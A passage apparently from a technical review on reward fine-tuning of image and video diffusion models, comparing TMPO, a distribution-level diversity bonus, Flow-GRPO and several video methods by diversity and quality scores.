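*TMPO* changes the objective. For each prompt, it generates 27 paths that share their early steps and branch three ways at three points. It then compares each path's share of the group's total probability with a target share that grows exponentially with the reward:

```
multiplier of a path   =   log( target share )  −  log( model's share )
```

If two paths have equal rewards and the model's shares are 0.9 and 0.1, both target shares are 0.5. The multipliers are −0.59 and 1.61, so training shifts probability towards the less probable path. Ordinary reward training would give both a multiplier of zero.

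*TMPO* proves that the average of these multipliers, weighted by the target shares, equals a forward KL, and therefore describes the method as mode covering. The proof applies only to the paths in the group, so a kind of image that the model never generates still has no effect. Path probabilities are also a poor way to detect lost variety. The noise at each branch has a fixed width, so the density of a newly sampled path depends only on the size of its random noise. If a model generates one composition nine times as often as another, it does so because more paths lead to that composition, which the densities of individual paths do not reveal. The theory therefore doesn't fully explain the gains in the experiments.

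Those gains are consistent across three rewards on FLUX.1-dev. *TMPO* measured diversity as the average distance between the features of ten images per prompt.

| Training reward | Original | Flow-GRPO | GARDO | TMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.211 | 0.201 | 0.238 | 0.247 |
| Text rendering | 0.215 | 0.208 | 0.228 | 0.241 |
| PickScore | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.212 | 0.252 |

(GARDO is an earlier method that gives extra reward to good images unlike their neighbours.)

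*TMPO* reports an average diversity gain of 9.1% over existing methods. Its method also scored highest on GenEval and PickScore when those were the training rewards, though Flow-GRPO was slightly better at rendering text. Both the quality and diversity measures are automatic.

### Rewarding the distribution directly

Passaro and colleagues keep the usual penalty on the network's predictions and add a bonus that depends on the whole distribution of generated images. In one version, an image's bonus is

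```
average distance to the model's other images   −   average distance to the original model's images
```

Suppose an image is a single number, and the original model produces −1 and +1 equally often. If the tuned model produces +1 90% of the time, an image at +1 gets a bonus of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and an image at −1 gets 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. Training therefore favours the rarer value. When the tuned model produces both values equally often, both bonuses are zero. A second version compares the means and covariances of image features, as FID does, and a third rewards images only for differing from one another.

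Passaro and colleagues compared models at the same reward, which matters because a method can appear to preserve diversity simply by training the model less. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, generated 64 images per prompt and measured diversity with DreamSim, a distance designed to agree with human judgments of similarity. The original model had a diversity of 0.302 on the GenEval prompts.

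| Training method | Diversity at a GenEval score of 0.95 |
|---|---|
| AWM | 0.095 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.109 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.155 |
| RAM, three penalty strengths | 0.163–0.184 |
| RAM with a distribution bonus, three versions | 0.199–0.218 |

(AWM, DiffusionNFT and RAM all use the pretraining loss in place of the likelihood.)

A stronger penalty helped RAM only up to a point, after which the model no longer reached 0.95. The bonus improved diversity further and added 3–9% to the time per training step, but the best version still lost 28% of the original diversity. As with text, some of that loss may come from removing errors, since the original model scored only 0.63 on GenEval. All the measurements are automatic. The method also preserves the original model's biases along with its diversity.

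Flow-GRPO lost 49% of the original diversity in this comparison but only 5% when *TMPO* tested it on the same kind of reward. The two papers used different image generators, diversity measures and training settings, so neither percentage is a general estimate of how much reward training reduces diversity.

### Video

Reward training takes much more memory and computation for video than for images, and some developers drop safeguards to save both. *ContentV* (2025) left out the KL penalty because the model was large, the sequences were long and memory was limited. It also found that a reward model based on a vision-language model gave more weight to literal agreement with the prompt than to overall quality, which led to worse videos. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports a similar problem with reward models trained for video, which can give higher scores to artistic styles that the prompt did not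 request.

Methods that work for images do not always transfer to video. In *FewStepRL* (2026), which trains generators that use only a few denoising steps, a version of GRPO lowered the training reward for video from 16.54 to 15.89 and the score for agreement with the text from 1.85 to 1.23.

*DiffusionART* (2026) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter HunyuanVideo model without a KL penalty and reached a visual-quality score of 5.5 in 63.4 GPU-hours, compared with 1,401.4 for DiffusionNFT. However, the reward model VideoReward provided both the training signal and the test scores, so this result shows faster optimisation of the reward, not necessarily better videos. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) instead combines rewards for text agreement, motion quality, human preference and tracked movement, which makes it harder for training to exploit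 a single score.

*Diffusion-DRF* reports 9,600 blind human judgments in addition to automatic scores. Sixteen annotators compared videos from the original and fine-tuned models for 200 prompts, judging how well each video matched its prompt. These judgments do not measure whether the fine-tuned model still produces varied videos for the same prompt.
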